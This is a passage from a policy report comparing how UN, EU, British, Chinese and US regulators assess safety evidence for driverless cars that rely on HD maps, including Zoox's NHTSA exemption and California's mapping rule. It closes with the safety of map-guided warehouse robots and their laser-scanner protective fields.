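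A few confirmatory tests cannot measure a miss rate, because a detector that misses 5% of kerbs would still pass ten independent runs about 60% of the time. The assessor will learn more by testing scenarios that the safety case gives reason to doubt the car can handle. In district X the first track runs used only pale kerbs on dark asphalt, so an obvious test is a dark kerb at night that is missing from the car's map. Another is a route that continues past the last mapped street, to check whether the car stops before it leaves the mapped area.

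### Reporting after approval

Makers have to monitor their vehicles in service and report significant safety events to the authorities. The draft guidance includes reporting templates and thresholds for critical occurrences. Under one proposed change, which GlobalAutoRegs summarises, makers would analyse all occurrences but might find that some need no corrective action.

The safety case affects what the maker has to report. When an ADS cannot continue, it has to reach a "mitigated risk condition", usually a safe stop. A July 2026 revision of the guidance gives, as an example of failure, an ADS that does not reach a safe state in the way the maker's safety case defined. If the case for district X allowed a stop in the traffic lane whenever the map and sensors disagreed, a car that stopped there for that reason would have behaved as documented. The experts postponed to the next phase the question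 of what to do when where a car stopped may have contributed to a collision.

The European Commission has also tested indicators that might warn of crashes. On a set of American driving recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. A score of 1 would be perfect and 0.5 no better than chance. Neither indicator replaces a count of map mismatches, because both depend on other road users being nearby, and a car driving down an empty closed lane towards a trench could look safe on both.

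### What the UN has left for later

A second phase is due to produce draft amendments by January 2029. Its agenda includes the description of the ODD, connectivity, remote assistance, and the thresholds at which a system update matters for approval. These thresholds are important for cars whose operators may correct their maps every day. If every correction needed the authority's agreement, cars would keep outdated entries for longer, but if none did, a faulty update could reach a whole fleet without outside review. The rule in district X would be a sensible compromise, since urgent updates there can only add restrictions.

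Trained models raise a similar question. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed an AI management system, under which authorities would examine how a company handles data, model development and changes, without having to approve each new model. This would let makers release improvements quickly, but a new release can miss kerbs that the old one detected. A check on procedures would reveal this only if the procedures required the maker to repeat the kerb tests and the auditor looked at the results.

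In a September 2026 paper, Britain listed requirements in the regulation that have no matching assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirement. Until WP.29 resolves these mismatches, one country's assessor could examine a requirement closely while another's does not, although both countries recognise the resulting approvals.

Another paper discusses whether to approve an ADS separately from the vehicle. Separate approval would spare suppliers repeated assessments, but it could make legal responsibility unclear, and suppliers might withhold information from carmakers. The same concerns apply to a developer that buys its map. Japan has asked for a discussion of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task. It expects these systems to depend less on HD maps but to make the cause of an accident harder to find.

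### The European Union

The EU adopted its rules four years before the UN did. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out how to approve the ADS of a fully automated vehicle, and the current consolidated version dates from 24 March 2026. The 2022 text limits its scope to vehicles that work in a predefined area, vehicles that drive a predefined route between fixed points, and cars that park themselves in predefined car parks. District X would count as a predefined area. Member states do not have to define such areas, and they keep the right to regulate how driverless vehicles operate in their traffic and local transport services.

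The maker submits an information document with its application, and the national approval authority or its technical service assesses the ADS. The document lists "Maps and positioning" as a major component of the system, alongside sensors and control units. A separate entry covers functions outside the vehicle, such as remote servers and roadside equipment, and would include a service that sends map updates. The maker also describes its safety concept, how it chose normal, critical and failure scenarios, and how the ADS behaves when conditions go beyond the ODD.

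The heading for maps does not specify how accurate or recent a map has to be, so these questions fall under the general safety test. The regulation defines operational safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards such as missed detections and disturbances from weather or infrastructure. A new kerb that is not on the map and that the sensors fail to detect fits this definition well. A corrupted map file falls under functional safety instead.

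Unreasonable risk means more risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in comparable services and situations. This seems a weaker standard than the UN's, because manual drivers include tired and careless ones. The annexes adopted in 2022 also gave an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, and allowed makers to justify other measures. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that rate directly would take about 30 million hours without a death. At 25 mph this is 750 million miles, nearly three times what Waymo had driven by June 2026. A maker therefore has to support the figure with an argument that combines simulation, component tests and driving data, and the authority has to judge that argument.

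The maker also assigns an identification number to the software that matters for approval. The definition of this number does not mention map data, so the number could stay the same even if the map changed completely. A careful maker would therefore agree in writing with the authority which map changes count as changes to the approved system.

Inside Global Tech expects the EU to bring Regulation 185 into its approval framework soon after adoption. A maker preparing an application now would do well to write its safety case to meet the UN's stricter comparison with a competent and careful driver, and to keep the map details requested in the EU's information document.

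### Great Britain

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a driverless vehicle in Great Britain needs both type approval and a separate authorisation. For type approval, the Department for Transport plans to assess the vehicle and the maker's safety management system, test methods and safety case against the UN regulation. For authorisation, the Secretary of State for Transport applies the Act's self-driving test, which requires the vehicle to have a feature designed to let it travel autonomously and to be capable of doing so "safely and legally".

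The Secretary of State must have particular regard to a statement of safety principles, which the government published in draft for consultation in June 2026. The department had not yet consulted on the details of the authorisation process, so makers did not know what evidence they would need beyond the type-approval file.

The draft sets the standard at the level of careful and competent human drivers, which is the minimum the Act requires. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported this level and 39% opposed it, with some wanting a higher standard because machines don't tire. The department replied that a higher standard has no agreed definition and would delay the safety benefits. It cited Waymo's record to January 2025, which showed 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles, but acknowledged that this came from one operator outside the UK. The record also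 provides no evidence about another developer's map of a British city such as Leeds or Cardiff.

Members of the public in six workshops tended to describe careful driving in terms of behaviour. Likewise, two government agencies, one of which runs the driving test, have developed behavioural competencies for automated vehicles. Testing these competencies should be a better way to assess map errors than average crash rates, provided the examiner picks streets that have changed since they were mapped.

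The consultation deals with the vehicle and its features. Some respondents to the government's earlier call for evidence wanted the principles to cover the supply chain, third-party providers and software updates, but the department considered many of these issues better handled elsewhere in the framework. The work of map suppliers, which are third-party providers, will therefore affect authorisation mainly through the general test of whether the vehicle can travel safely and legally.

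That test requires a car to drive legally, and a car that kept the old default speed limit after the Welsh change of 2023 would have broken the law even if it never hit anything. A maker should therefore be able to show how it learns of legal changes before they take effect and how it confirms that every car has the new value.

An authorisation under the Act can restrict a self-driving feature to particular locations and circumstances. The Act also creates permits for automated passenger services such as robotaxis, and each permit specifies the area where the operator may carry passengers. If the service resembles a taxi, the local licensing authority must consent. A council asked for consent could reasonably ask how the operator will use the council's roadworks notices.

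### China

China sets its requirements in a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the government published it on 30 July 2026, and it applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. It covers cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 or Level 4 systems, which work only in stated conditions. At Level 3 a person has to take over when prompted, while at Level 4 the system handles the fallback itself.

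China's representative told GRVA in January 2026 that the national rules followed the draft GTR but had additional and more detailed provisions, according to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A maker can therefore expect to reuse much of its work for the UN rules, including its safety case, but that may not be enough. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology decides which vehicle types may enter the Chinese market, and admits only those that comply with mandatory standards.

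If a Level 3 user does not take over, the standard requires the system to carry out a minimum-risk manoeuvre and to be capable of changing lanes to do so. Changing lanes is safer than stopping in a fast lane, but it makes accurate lane information more important. If the map is outdated, the car could move into a lane that a road crew has closed, so the developer should test the manoeuvre with both correct and incorrect lane entries in the map.

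China also regulates map data under surveying law, which is separate from the vehicle standard and is the basis for Shanghai's reviews of HD maps. In August 2022 the Ministry of Natural Resources issued a notice that treated connected vehicles' collection and processing of location data, images and lidar scans as surveying, which only licensed organisations may carry out. A foreign developer would therefore need a licensed Chinese partner to run the fleet reporting used to correct a map within hours. A safety case written for California that relies on such reporting would need new evidence, for use in China, that the partner can correct the map as quickly.

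### The regimes compared

Under all four sets of rules, the developer of the car in district X would have to provide most of the evidence about outdated map entries on its own initiative.

| | UN Regulation 185 and GTR 26 | EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Great Britain | China, GB 44721:2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the maker submits | Safety management system, safety case, results of simulation, track and road tests | Information document, safety concept, safety management system, test results | The UN evidence for type approval, then an application for authorisation | Evidence of compliance with the standard, which follows the draft GTR and adds detail |
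| Who checks it | Approval authority or its technical service; under the GTR, whoever each country designates | National approval authority or its technical service | Approval authority, then the Secretary of State for Transport | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology |
| What counts as enough | At least the safety of a competent and careful human driver | No more risk than a manually driven vehicle in comparable service | Able to travel safely and legally; the draft principles use the careful and competent driver | Compliance with a mandatory standard |
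| Maps and external data | Proposed guidance names map data in the system description; general driving duties cover wrong entries | Entries for maps and positioning and for functions outside the vehicle; the general risk test covers wrong entries | The general test of safe and legal travel | Surveying law governs map data separately |
| Geographic limits | The ODD that the maker defines | A predefined area, route or car park | Locations named in the authorisation, and the area of a passenger permit | The conditions stated for the system |
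| Position in December 2026 | Regulation 185 open to objections until about 30 January 2027; guidance due for a vote in March 2027 | In force, as amended in 2026 | Act passed; principles in draft | Published; applies to new types from July 2027 |

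## Evidence for permission to operate in the United States

If the developer of the car in district X took it to an American city, no national authority would have to approve it first. Manufacturers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes those standards, investigates defects, can order recalls, and can exempt small numbers of vehicles from particular standards. The states decide who may operate driverless vehicles on their roads.

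No federal rule requires a safety case from every robotaxi developer. A car with a steering wheel and pedals that meets the federal standards can carry passengers with nobody in the driver's seat, using a map that no outsider has checked, as long as the state permits the service. The evidence that every developer must send NHTSA mostly concerns past crashes. NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving ADSs between June and December 2025, according to its *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026). The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety complains that most companies do not report their mileage, which makes it impossible to calculate a crash rate (Funk and O'Neil, 2026, *A robotaxi with no steering wheel just got the green light*).

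### Why Zoox needed an exemption

Robotaxis without the usual human controls need federal approval, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. Zoox's vehicle has no steering wheel or brake pedal, because no human is meant to drive it. Waymo's current fleet has the usual controls and does not need this approval.

Zoox at first self-certified the vehicle. NHTSA ordered the company to explain the basis for its certification, opened an audit in March 2023, and inspected two vehicles. The December 2024 inspection report listed multiple apparent breaches of the standards, and Zoox then decided to apply for an exemption. By then, two years had passed since the company answered NHTSA's order, so a check on self-certification can come long after the manufacturer certifies a vehicle.

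NHTSA can grant a general exemption, under rules known as Part 555, if it finds that the exemption is consistent with the public interest and the aims of federal vehicle safety law. The application must also meet at least one of four conditions:

- Compliance would cause substantial economic hardship to a maker that has tried in good faith to comply.
- The exemption would help to develop or test a new safety feature at least as safe as the standard.
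- The exemption would help to develop or test a low-emission vehicle without unreasonably lowering its safety.
- Compliance would prevent the maker from selling a vehicle whose overall safety is at least equal to that of nonexempt vehicles.

Zoox relied on the last of these, which allows a maker up to 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months, for up to two years. The comparison covers the whole vehicle, so a maker can offset a missing feature with other protection.

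According to NHTSA's *Zoox* (2026), Zoox applied in August 2025 for exemption from parts of eight standards, which cover defrosting, wipers, lights, rear visibility, brakes, interior impacts, glazing and crash protection. The application explained each departure from the standards, described the ADS and how Zoox would operate it, and included nine appendices. NHTSA then asked for more information about the design, the ADS and operations. Zoox claimed confidentiality for parts of this material, so the public received redacted versions.

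### The objections and the decision

The public filed 120 comments on Zoox's application, according to NHTSA's *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption* (2026). The R Street Institute (2026), an American think tank, supported the application. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had not given detailed evidence that its vehicles could operate safely on public roads. The group's general counsel, Peter Kurdock, told Funk and O'Neil that "there really was no data behind the promises". Parts of the file are redacted, so outsiders can't tell how much of the missing data Zoox gave the agency in confidence.

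NHTSA (2026) granted the exemption from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028. The agency found that the vehicle "would provide an equivalent level of safety" to one that meets the standards, according to the law firm Baker Donelson's *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*. NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, justified much of this by arguing that steering wheels, wipers and side mirrors exist for a human driver, so a vehicle without a human driver does not really need them.

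That argument is persuasive about wipers, but it provides no evidence about how the software drives. For the software, NHTSA relied heavily on continuing oversight, explaining that it can focus its first review on what a vehicle can do now because it can change the operating terms later. The exemption therefore does not establish that Zoox's stored map is accurate or that its vehicles cope when the map is wrong, and the legal test requires neither.

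### The operational authorization

Under the new approach, a grant permanently requires the maker to follow an "operational authorization", which limits where and how the vehicles run. NHTSA issues the first authorization with the grant, so the maker can start service at once. The maker can later ask for new locations, different terms or added vehicle capabilities. NHTSA places each authorization in a public docket. People could comment on Zoox's application before the decision, but NHTSA can change the operating terms by letter, and such a letter could add a new city with a newly surveyed map.

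Baker Donelson lists the main conditions for Zoox:

- Trained remote assistants must be available at all times.
- The vehicles may not operate in adverse weather.
- Zoox must tell NHTSA about major software and hardware releases.
- It must report monthly on events such as disengagements of the ADS, lane departures and traffic citations.
- It must be able to stop the whole fleet if NHTSA orders it to because of an imminent safety risk.

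NHTSA can modify, suspend or revoke the authorization. Zoox still needed state and local approval to charge fares and planned to begin paid rides in Las Vegas on 10 August, according to AutoTechInsight's *Zoox starts paid Las Vegas robo-taxi rides on Aug. 10 after exemption*.

An earlier permission shows in more detail how such limits work, though its terms differ from those of the July grant. In August 2025 NHTSA (2025) let Zoox run a free demonstration service under 28 conditions. The vehicles could use only listed routes and areas, with a cap on the posted speed limit in each. The last column below uses the same braking assumptions as the earlier kerb calculation, a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared.

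| Area | Highest speed limit on permitted roads | Distance needed to stop |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 25 mph | 16 metres |
| Foster City, California | 40 mph | 37 metres |
| Clark County, Nevada | 45 mph | 47 metres |

A car that detects a low, unmapped kerb from 15 metres away would almost stop in time on the San Francisco streets, but would reach it at high speed on the fastest Nevada roads. Speed caps by area are therefore useful for limiting the harm from map errors, if the regulator knows the detection distance.

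NHTSA also banned operation in winds above 25 mph and in "heavy rain", but gave no rainfall rate. The agency asked for at least 45 days to answer a request to change the operating conditions, and it counted new routes as a change. Corrections to the map's lane entries on approved streets presumably did not count, because waiting for approval would have left the map out of date for weeks at a time.

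Zoox also had to send monthly reports of events such as unplanned help from remote staff and braking harder than 0.5 g. If a car detected an unmapped kerb late and braked at 0.51 g, Zoox would have to report it. Each report gave the time, place, weather, speed, software version and a description of what started the event. NHTSA could have compared the places with roadworks permits to find streets where the map had probably failed. However, it did not require the map version, so an investigator might not have known which lane layout the car was using.

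Zoox also had to report each vehicle's monthly mileage. This makes it possible to calculate rates per mile for a fleet under an exemption, while developers whose cars meet the standards can keep their mileage private.

### What NHTSA asks applicants about the ODD and the map

NHTSA's *Interim Part 555 Guidance and Enhanced Application Instructions* lists the information the agency finds useful in an application. Its suggestions for automated vehicles are optional, but NHTSA says a better-supported application is more likely to succeed. The right-hand column below shows what the developer of the car in district X could add about its map.

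| Subject | What NHTSA suggests | What the developer could add |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | Speeds, road types, places, times, weather and work zones, and how the ODD may expand | The minimum lane width, and how the car handles streets that differ from the map |
| Leaving the ODD | How the vehicle detects this and what it does next | The runtime monitor's miss rate on changed streets |
| Safety case | How the company assesses evidence, its performance thresholds, its validation methods and any outside assessment | The failed claim that it finds changes within 24 hours |
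| Updates | How the company controls changes to maps, software and hardware | The checks on each map release, and the rule that urgent updates can only add restrictions |
| Sensing and braking | The limits of sensor coverage and the shortest stopping distance from top speed | The distance at which the car detects a low kerb |
| Traffic law | How the company identifies the laws that apply, before and during operation | How it learns of a new speed limit before the limit takes effect |

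NHTSA refers applicants to ISO 34503 for describing an ODD, and to UL 4600, ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for safety work. It also suggests maps or aerial views of the first planned routes, but these would show where the service runs and need not show what the car has stored. NHTSA mentions the driving map only as a component that the company updates. The list has no item on localisation, so an applicant could answer every question without saying how accurately the car finds its position or what it does when it cannot. This is a serious omission for a vehicle that relies on a prebuilt map. NHTSA could fix much of it by asking for the alert limit and the evidence behind the protection level.

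The agency invited comments on the guidance for 30 days from the end of July 2026. The guidance lists a safety case among the information applicants may also use to support their claim of equal safety, so makers have a reason to submit one even though it is optional.

### California's permits

California requires more. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. The state approved new rules on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Robotaxi companies must also meet separate California Public Utilities Commission requirements. These are unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

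The deployment rules in California DMV's *Order to Adopt* require the maker of an ordinary driverless car to drive at least 50,000 autonomous miles throughout the intended ODD on a driverless testing permit before applying to deploy it. Inside Global Tech puts the total for the testing stages at 100,000 miles. A maker of heavy trucks needs 500,000 miles with a driver and another 500,000 without, and can drive some of those miles in other states.

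These distances are too short to establish a crash rate. By the 3/n rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash shows only that the rate is below about 60 per million miles, roughly 16 times the human rate in Waymo's cities. But they are long enough to test how cars handle an outdated map. If Lambert and Hays' estimate for Argo AI's fleet held for another developer, its cars would pass about 150 places with an outdated map in 50,000 miles. A developer that found all 150 and showed that its cars handled each one safely could claim, by the same rule, a failure rate below about 2% at such places. The DMV requires developers to report collisions, hard braking and immobilised vehicles during testing, but not the number of map mismatches.

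The application must comprehensively describe a safety case, including the evidence for functional safety, safety of the intended function, AI safety, cybersecurity and operational safety. The DMV may consult outside experts. It first receives a description of the evidence, so for district X it could read that a survey had checked 3,000 map entries without learning that the survey used the same software as the map. The DMV can ask for more information, but a reviewer would have to think of asking how independent the survey was.

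To get approval, the maker must submit everything required and do enough testing to satisfy the DMV that its ADS poses no unreasonable risk of accident, death or injury. It must also certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving autonomously outside their ODD. This gives developers a reason to leave map accuracy out of the ODD. If "the lane layout matches the map" were one of the ODD's conditions, a car that missed a new kerb and kept driving autonomously would be operating outside its ODD, contrary to the certification.

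#### The rule on mapping information

California is unusual in dealing with map upkeep directly. The maker must certify that it has processes for updating the location and mapping information that the ADS uses, "on a continual basis consistent with changes to the physical environment". These processes must take account of reliable public information where appropriate, which could include a city's roadworks notices. The maker must also certify that it will update the ADS for changes in traffic law by the date a new law or local ordinance takes effect. If the car is privately owned, the maker must not let it drive itself until the available updates are installed.

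The mapping rule sets no time limit and no error rate. The developer in district X could truthfully certify its process even though its cars had failed to report three changes in a year. The rule refers to changes "captured by the maps and vehicle's sensors", so a maker might argue that it doesn't cover a kerb no sensor had detected. The rule for emergencies, which has applied since July 2026, does set a time limit. The maker must direct its fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes of a message from emergency officials. The state could set a longer limit for acting on a notice of permanent roadworks.

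Another provision, for heavy trucks, bars staff who choose a detour from relying solely on commercial mapping programs that do not show where that type of truck can legally drive. A truck following directions that are accurate for cars could end up on a road too narrow or too weak for it.

#### Changes that need a new application

A permit holder needs approval for seven kinds of change:

1. a different level of automation;
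2. a new type of road;
3. a rise of more than 15 mph in top speed;
4. a new geographic area;
5. the removal of a restriction, such as one on weather;
6. a new make or model of vehicle;
7. different days or hours of operation.

The maker then has to submit an updated safety case and, for ordinary cars, drive at least 25,000 test miles in the intended ODD. Adding a new district therefore brings the map under review again. However, the list of seven changes doesn't include a new software release or a new map of streets already on the permit. A maker could replace its survey company, map and kerb detector without applying again, if it made none of the seven changes. The DMV could close this gap by asking makers to notify it when they change how they make or check the map, without having to approve each map correction.

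If something goes wrong, the department can restrict a service without suspending it. It can reduce the fleet, the hours or the ODD, or require a person on board. If a maker's map updates were failing in one district, the DMV could exclude that district until the maker fixed them.

### A lighter approach in Texas

Texas requires much less evidence. Under Senate Bill 2807, passed in 2025, a company needs authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless vehicles commercially. It submits statements that the vehicles can obey traffic law, record data, and reach a safe state if the ADS fails, along with proof of such things as insurance and a plan for emergency services. Texas does not require a safety case or a minimum test mileage for authorization, though it can suspend a company whose vehicles endanger the public.

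A developer could therefore have to describe a safety case for its car in San Diego but only provide a set of statements for the same car in Dallas. The Texas approach lets a developer that relies on its map expand faster, but residents and cities are less likely to learn about a weakness before the service starts. The developer's insurer might be the only outsider to ask about it.

### Proposals in Washington

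Several proposals would change the federal part of this system. The positions below are the latest reported in the sources, mostly from summer 2026.

| Proposal | What it would do about safety evidence | Position |
|---|---|---|
| AV STEP | Voluntary federal programme with independent assessment of a developer's safety case and safety management | NHTSA proposed it in January 2025 and has not made it final |
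| SELF DRIVE Act | Require a safety case and raise the cap on exempt vehicles | House bill, not law |
| BUILD America 250 Act | Require a safety case for automated commercial trucks and buses | House transport committee had advanced it by the end of July 2026 |
| NHTSA guidance | Advise on emergency responders, safety management, remote assistance and behaviour after a crash | Public docket opened in July 2026 |
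| Federal performance standards | Set tests that every ADS would have to pass | NHTSA began the process in March 2026 |

NHTSA's proposed AV STEP would come closest to the independent review that UL 4600 encourages. Zoox cited the proposal in its 2025 request for the demonstration permission as evidence that NHTSA could allow some commercial operation in a research programme. NHTSA's July 2026 account of its recent work on automated vehicles does not list AV STEP, and the agency has put its effort into exemptions, guidance and standards.

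The draft truck bill has the most detailed federal description of a safety case. The law firm Baker Donelson reports that a maker would have to document that its vehicle is at least as safe as a comparable one with a human driver. The safety case would cover hardware and software, the full ODD, engineering and validation methods, cybersecurity, safety management, monitoring in use, and how the vehicle recognises the limits of its ODD. The firm's list does not mention maps, but if a truck reads its road type from a map, its maker could hardly explain how it recognises those limits without describing the map. Baker Donelson judged that efforts in Congress had stalled for the time being.

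The administration has somewhat different priorities. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) quotes a July letter in which Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy asked Congress to lift the caps on exempt vehicles and set up a voluntary pilot programme that would override state laws. He wanted to make safety management systems and national data sharing mandatory, but did not include safety cases. If Congress gave the pilot programme that power, companies in it might no longer have to meet California's mapping rule, and nothing in the federal plans so far would replace it.

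NHTSA has also begun a three-year, $5 million partnership with a consortium run by the engineering society SAE to gather data for the performance standards, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. Such standards must meet a safety need, be practicable, and be "stated in objective terms". Test procedures must also be objective, so that a maker can determine for itself whether its vehicle complies.

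This condition also affects how the United States can use the UN rules. NHTSA asked for public comments on the draft GTR in early 2026, and the United States voted for the final text in June. The GTR's safety case and audit of safety management both rely on an assessor's judgement, so they would be difficult to turn into a federal standard under the objectivity rule. NHTSA might therefore adopt the driving requirements first and leave the safety case to guidance or a new law.

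### Whether every developer should need a safety case

The best argument for a federal requirement is that how closely a vehicle is reviewed now depends on its controls rather than its driving system. Zoox had to answer questions about its ADS because its vehicle has no brake pedal, but a company that fits the same software and map to an ordinary car can avoid those questions. NHTSA is also rewriting the standards for vehicles without manual controls, and says that individual exemptions may eventually become unnecessary. If that happened before the performance standards were ready, the agency would lose its main occasion for reviewing a developer's safety evidence before deployment.

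Opponents can cite the objectivity rule. A manufacturer knows whether its brakes stop a car within a set distance, but two competent assessors may disagree about whether the evidence on outdated maps is enough. A company that cannot predict whether its evidence will be accepted may delay a vehicle that is safer than human drivers. Zoox waited eleven months for its exemption. If each release took that long to approve, fleets would be using old software and old maps.

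Performance tests avoid that problem, but a map-based car can pass a published test simply because its developer has mapped the test site. NHTSA could deal with this by letting the tester move a kerb or a lane after the developer has mapped the site. The standard could still be objective if it defined the range of movements in advance.

Congress could require every developer to keep a current safety case, without requiring approval before each release. Developers would have to produce the safety case when NHTSA asked, with penalties for false statements. This would suit the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, because NHTSA already demands the basis for a certification when it has doubts, as it did with Zoox in 2022. Any delay would fall on developers whose evidence looked weak, and after a kerb strike investigators could check what the company had known about its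 map before the trip.

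## Evidence for mobile robots on mapped sites

Robots in warehouses and factories also navigate by prebuilt maps, but their makers seldom have to show that the map is correct. Suppose a robot turns into an aisle that its map shows as empty, where a worker is kneeling. The navigation software may plan a path through the worker. However, the robot also has a safety-rated laser scanner, a sensor designed and certified to detect people, which sweeps a flat beam at about shin height. If anything enters the protective field, a zone of set size in front of the robot, the scanner triggers the brakes through a circuit that the navigation software cannot override.

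A map error can therefore send the robot towards a person or a rack, but the robot stops before it touches either. A stationary robot on a level floor rarely hurts anyone, so the error causes a delay rather than an injury. The safety case needs evidence about the scanner, the brakes and the size of the field, but not a survey of the map, even if the robot relies on the map being correct when it plans a route.

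Driverless cars cannot easily use this argument. Under the earlier braking assumptions, a car needs about 23 metres to stop from 50 km/h, but the protective fields of certified scanners reach less than 10 metres. A car that stops in a traffic lane may also cause a collision.

### How long the protective field has to be

The field must be at least as long as the robot's stopping distance. A robot at 1.5 m/s that takes 0.25 seconds to respond covers 0.375 metres before it starts to brake. Braking at 1 m/s² takes another 1.125 metres, for a total of 1.5 metres. At 0.8 m/s the two distances are 0.2 and 0.32 metres, or 0.52 metres in total. A real field also needs extra length to allow for measurement error and worn brakes.

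Most robots switch between several fields, because a long field in a tight space would stop the robot for every table leg. This is dangerous if the active field is too short for the robot's speed. A robot travelling at 1.5 m/s with only the 0.52-metre field active covers 0.375 metres before it starts braking, which leaves 0.145 metres to slow down. It would hit a person standing at the edge of the field at about 1.4 m/s.

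### Where the scanner does not protect anyone

The argument depends on the scanner detecting anything the robot might harm, or be harmed by, early enough for the robot to stop. Several ordinary features of buildings prevent this.

| Condition | Why the scanner fails | Remedy that does not depend on the map |
|---|---|---|
| Drop, such as an open loading dock | A flat beam above the floor meets nothing, so the edge looks like free space | A raised barrier, or sensors that point down at the floor |
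| Glass door or wall | Much of the laser light passes through | An opaque strip at the height of the beam |
| Overhanging load or tabletop | The object is above the beam | Sensors at other heights, or a rule against leaving raised forks in aisles |
| Blind corner | The rack hides a person until the robot is too close | A lower speed, a mirror for staff, or a barrier that makes people step out further away |
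| Muted zone, where the robot ignores its scanner | The robot has to drive up to a conveyor that would otherwise stop it | Very low speed, and a fence or light curtain around the station |

If a worker steps out from a blind corner 0.6 metres in front of a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s, the robot will still be moving at about 1.3 m/s when it reaches the worker. It could stop in time only if it were travelling at about 0.87 m/s or less.

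Loads can also stick out beyond the area the field protects, or slide forward when the robot brakes hard. According to the American National Standards Institute's summary of the standard for driverless trucks, the load must stay within the manufacturer's limits during an emergency or protective stop.

### How the map gets back into the safety function

Many sites deal with these hazards by marking zones on the robot's map. The integrator, the company that installs the robots, may draw a slow zone before a blind corner or a forbidden area around a loading dock. Zones are cheap and easy to change, but they make safety depend on the map and on the robot locating itself correctly. If a forbidden area on the map is the only thing keeping a robot away from the dock edge, a position error of one metre can send it over.

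Field switching is a less obvious case. Suppose the map sets a limit of 0.8 m/s and the 0.52-metre field around a packing station. A robot travelling at 1.5 m/s in the main aisle mistakes one row of identical racks for another and calculates that it is at the packing station. The field shortens immediately, but the robot takes 0.7 seconds to slow down, so the field is too short for about 0.8 metres of travel. If separate software controls the speed and still has the old position, the field could stay too short for much longer.

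Slopes cause the opposite problem, because the robot may fail to slow down where it should. A 5% downhill gradient reduces braking deceleration by about 0.49 m/s², so a robot travelling at 1.5 m/s needs about 2.6 metres to stop instead of 1.5. If the ramp's slow zone exists only on the map and the robot wrongly locates itself on the level floor beside the ramp, the normal field is more than a metre too short.

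Once a robot's position determines which protective field it uses, the developer needs the same kind of evidence about localisation that the earlier calculations required for cars. ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related parts of machine controls, grades those parts by performance level from a to e. Level d, the usual requirement for detecting people, allows between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour. A robot that matches the wrong racks once in 10,000 hours has a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is at least 100 times too high unless something else catches the error. A fleet of 100 such robots, each working 16 hours a day, would make this error about every six days.

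Removing the dependence on localisation is usually easier than proving that localisation is this reliable. The safety controller can choose the field from the wheel speed, measured by safety-rated sensors, so that a robot at 1.5 m/s has the long field wherever it is. The integrator can require the robot to read a tag fixed to the floor at the station before muting the scanner, and can let the map add restrictions but never lift them, as with the urgent updates in district X. For the ramp, the integrator can size every field for the steepest slope on the site, though the robots will then stop more often for harmless objects.

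### What the standards ask for, and from whom

The main standard for these machines is ISO 3691-4, on driverless industrial trucks. The June 2023 edition explicitly includes autonomous mobile robots as well as older automated guided vehicles (ISO, 2023). ISO states in the scope that the condition of the operating zone has a significant effect on safety, and Annex A specifies how to prepare the zone.

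Site preparation starts with sorting the floor into zones. In an ordinary operating zone, people can walk among the trucks, so each path needs enough clearance, usually 0.5 metres on each side, that a truck cannot crush someone against a rack. An area with less clearance is an operating hazard zone, which needs markings and lower speeds. Only authorised people may enter a restricted zone, and a confined zone has a physical enclosure that stops the trucks when somebody enters. Moving a rack by 20 centimetres can therefore turn an ordinary zone into a hazard zone, even if every robot detects the rack and drives round it.

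Commissioning, which has its own clause in the standard, checks the finished installation. A convincing record would show the stopping distance with the heaviest load on the steepest slope, and the active field on both sides of every boundary where the field changes. It would also show tests with the standard's dummy shapes, which include a cylinder 20 centimetres thick lying on the floor to represent a fallen person. To test whether the map has become part of the safety function, the commissioning team can give the robot a false position and record whether any field becomes too short.

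A mobile robot with an arm needs more evidence than one without, because the arm can reach beyond a protective field sized for the base alone. The two parts of ISO 10218, revised in 2025, cover the industrial robot itself and the application that an integrator builds with it. The American R15.08 standard covers mobile robots with or without arms, and it also has separate parts for makers and integrators.

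| Party | Answers for | Evidence | Question to ask about the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | Scanner, brakes, control system and stated limits of use | Performance-level calculations, stopping tests, instructions | Does any safety function use the robot's position? |
| Integrator | Routes, zones, fields and muting at this site | Site risk assessment, commissioning record | Which hazards does only the map protect against? |
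| Site owner | Floor, clearances, markings, training and repairs | Inspections, brake tests, log of layout changes | Who checks the fields after somebody moves a rack? |

A performance level concerns how often the safety circuit fails dangerously, so a scanner can meet level d even if its field is one metre too short. The integrator is mostly responsible for the length of the field, and a buyer who asks only for the maker's certificate will not learn whether the length is right.

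### Learned safety functions under the EU Machinery Regulation

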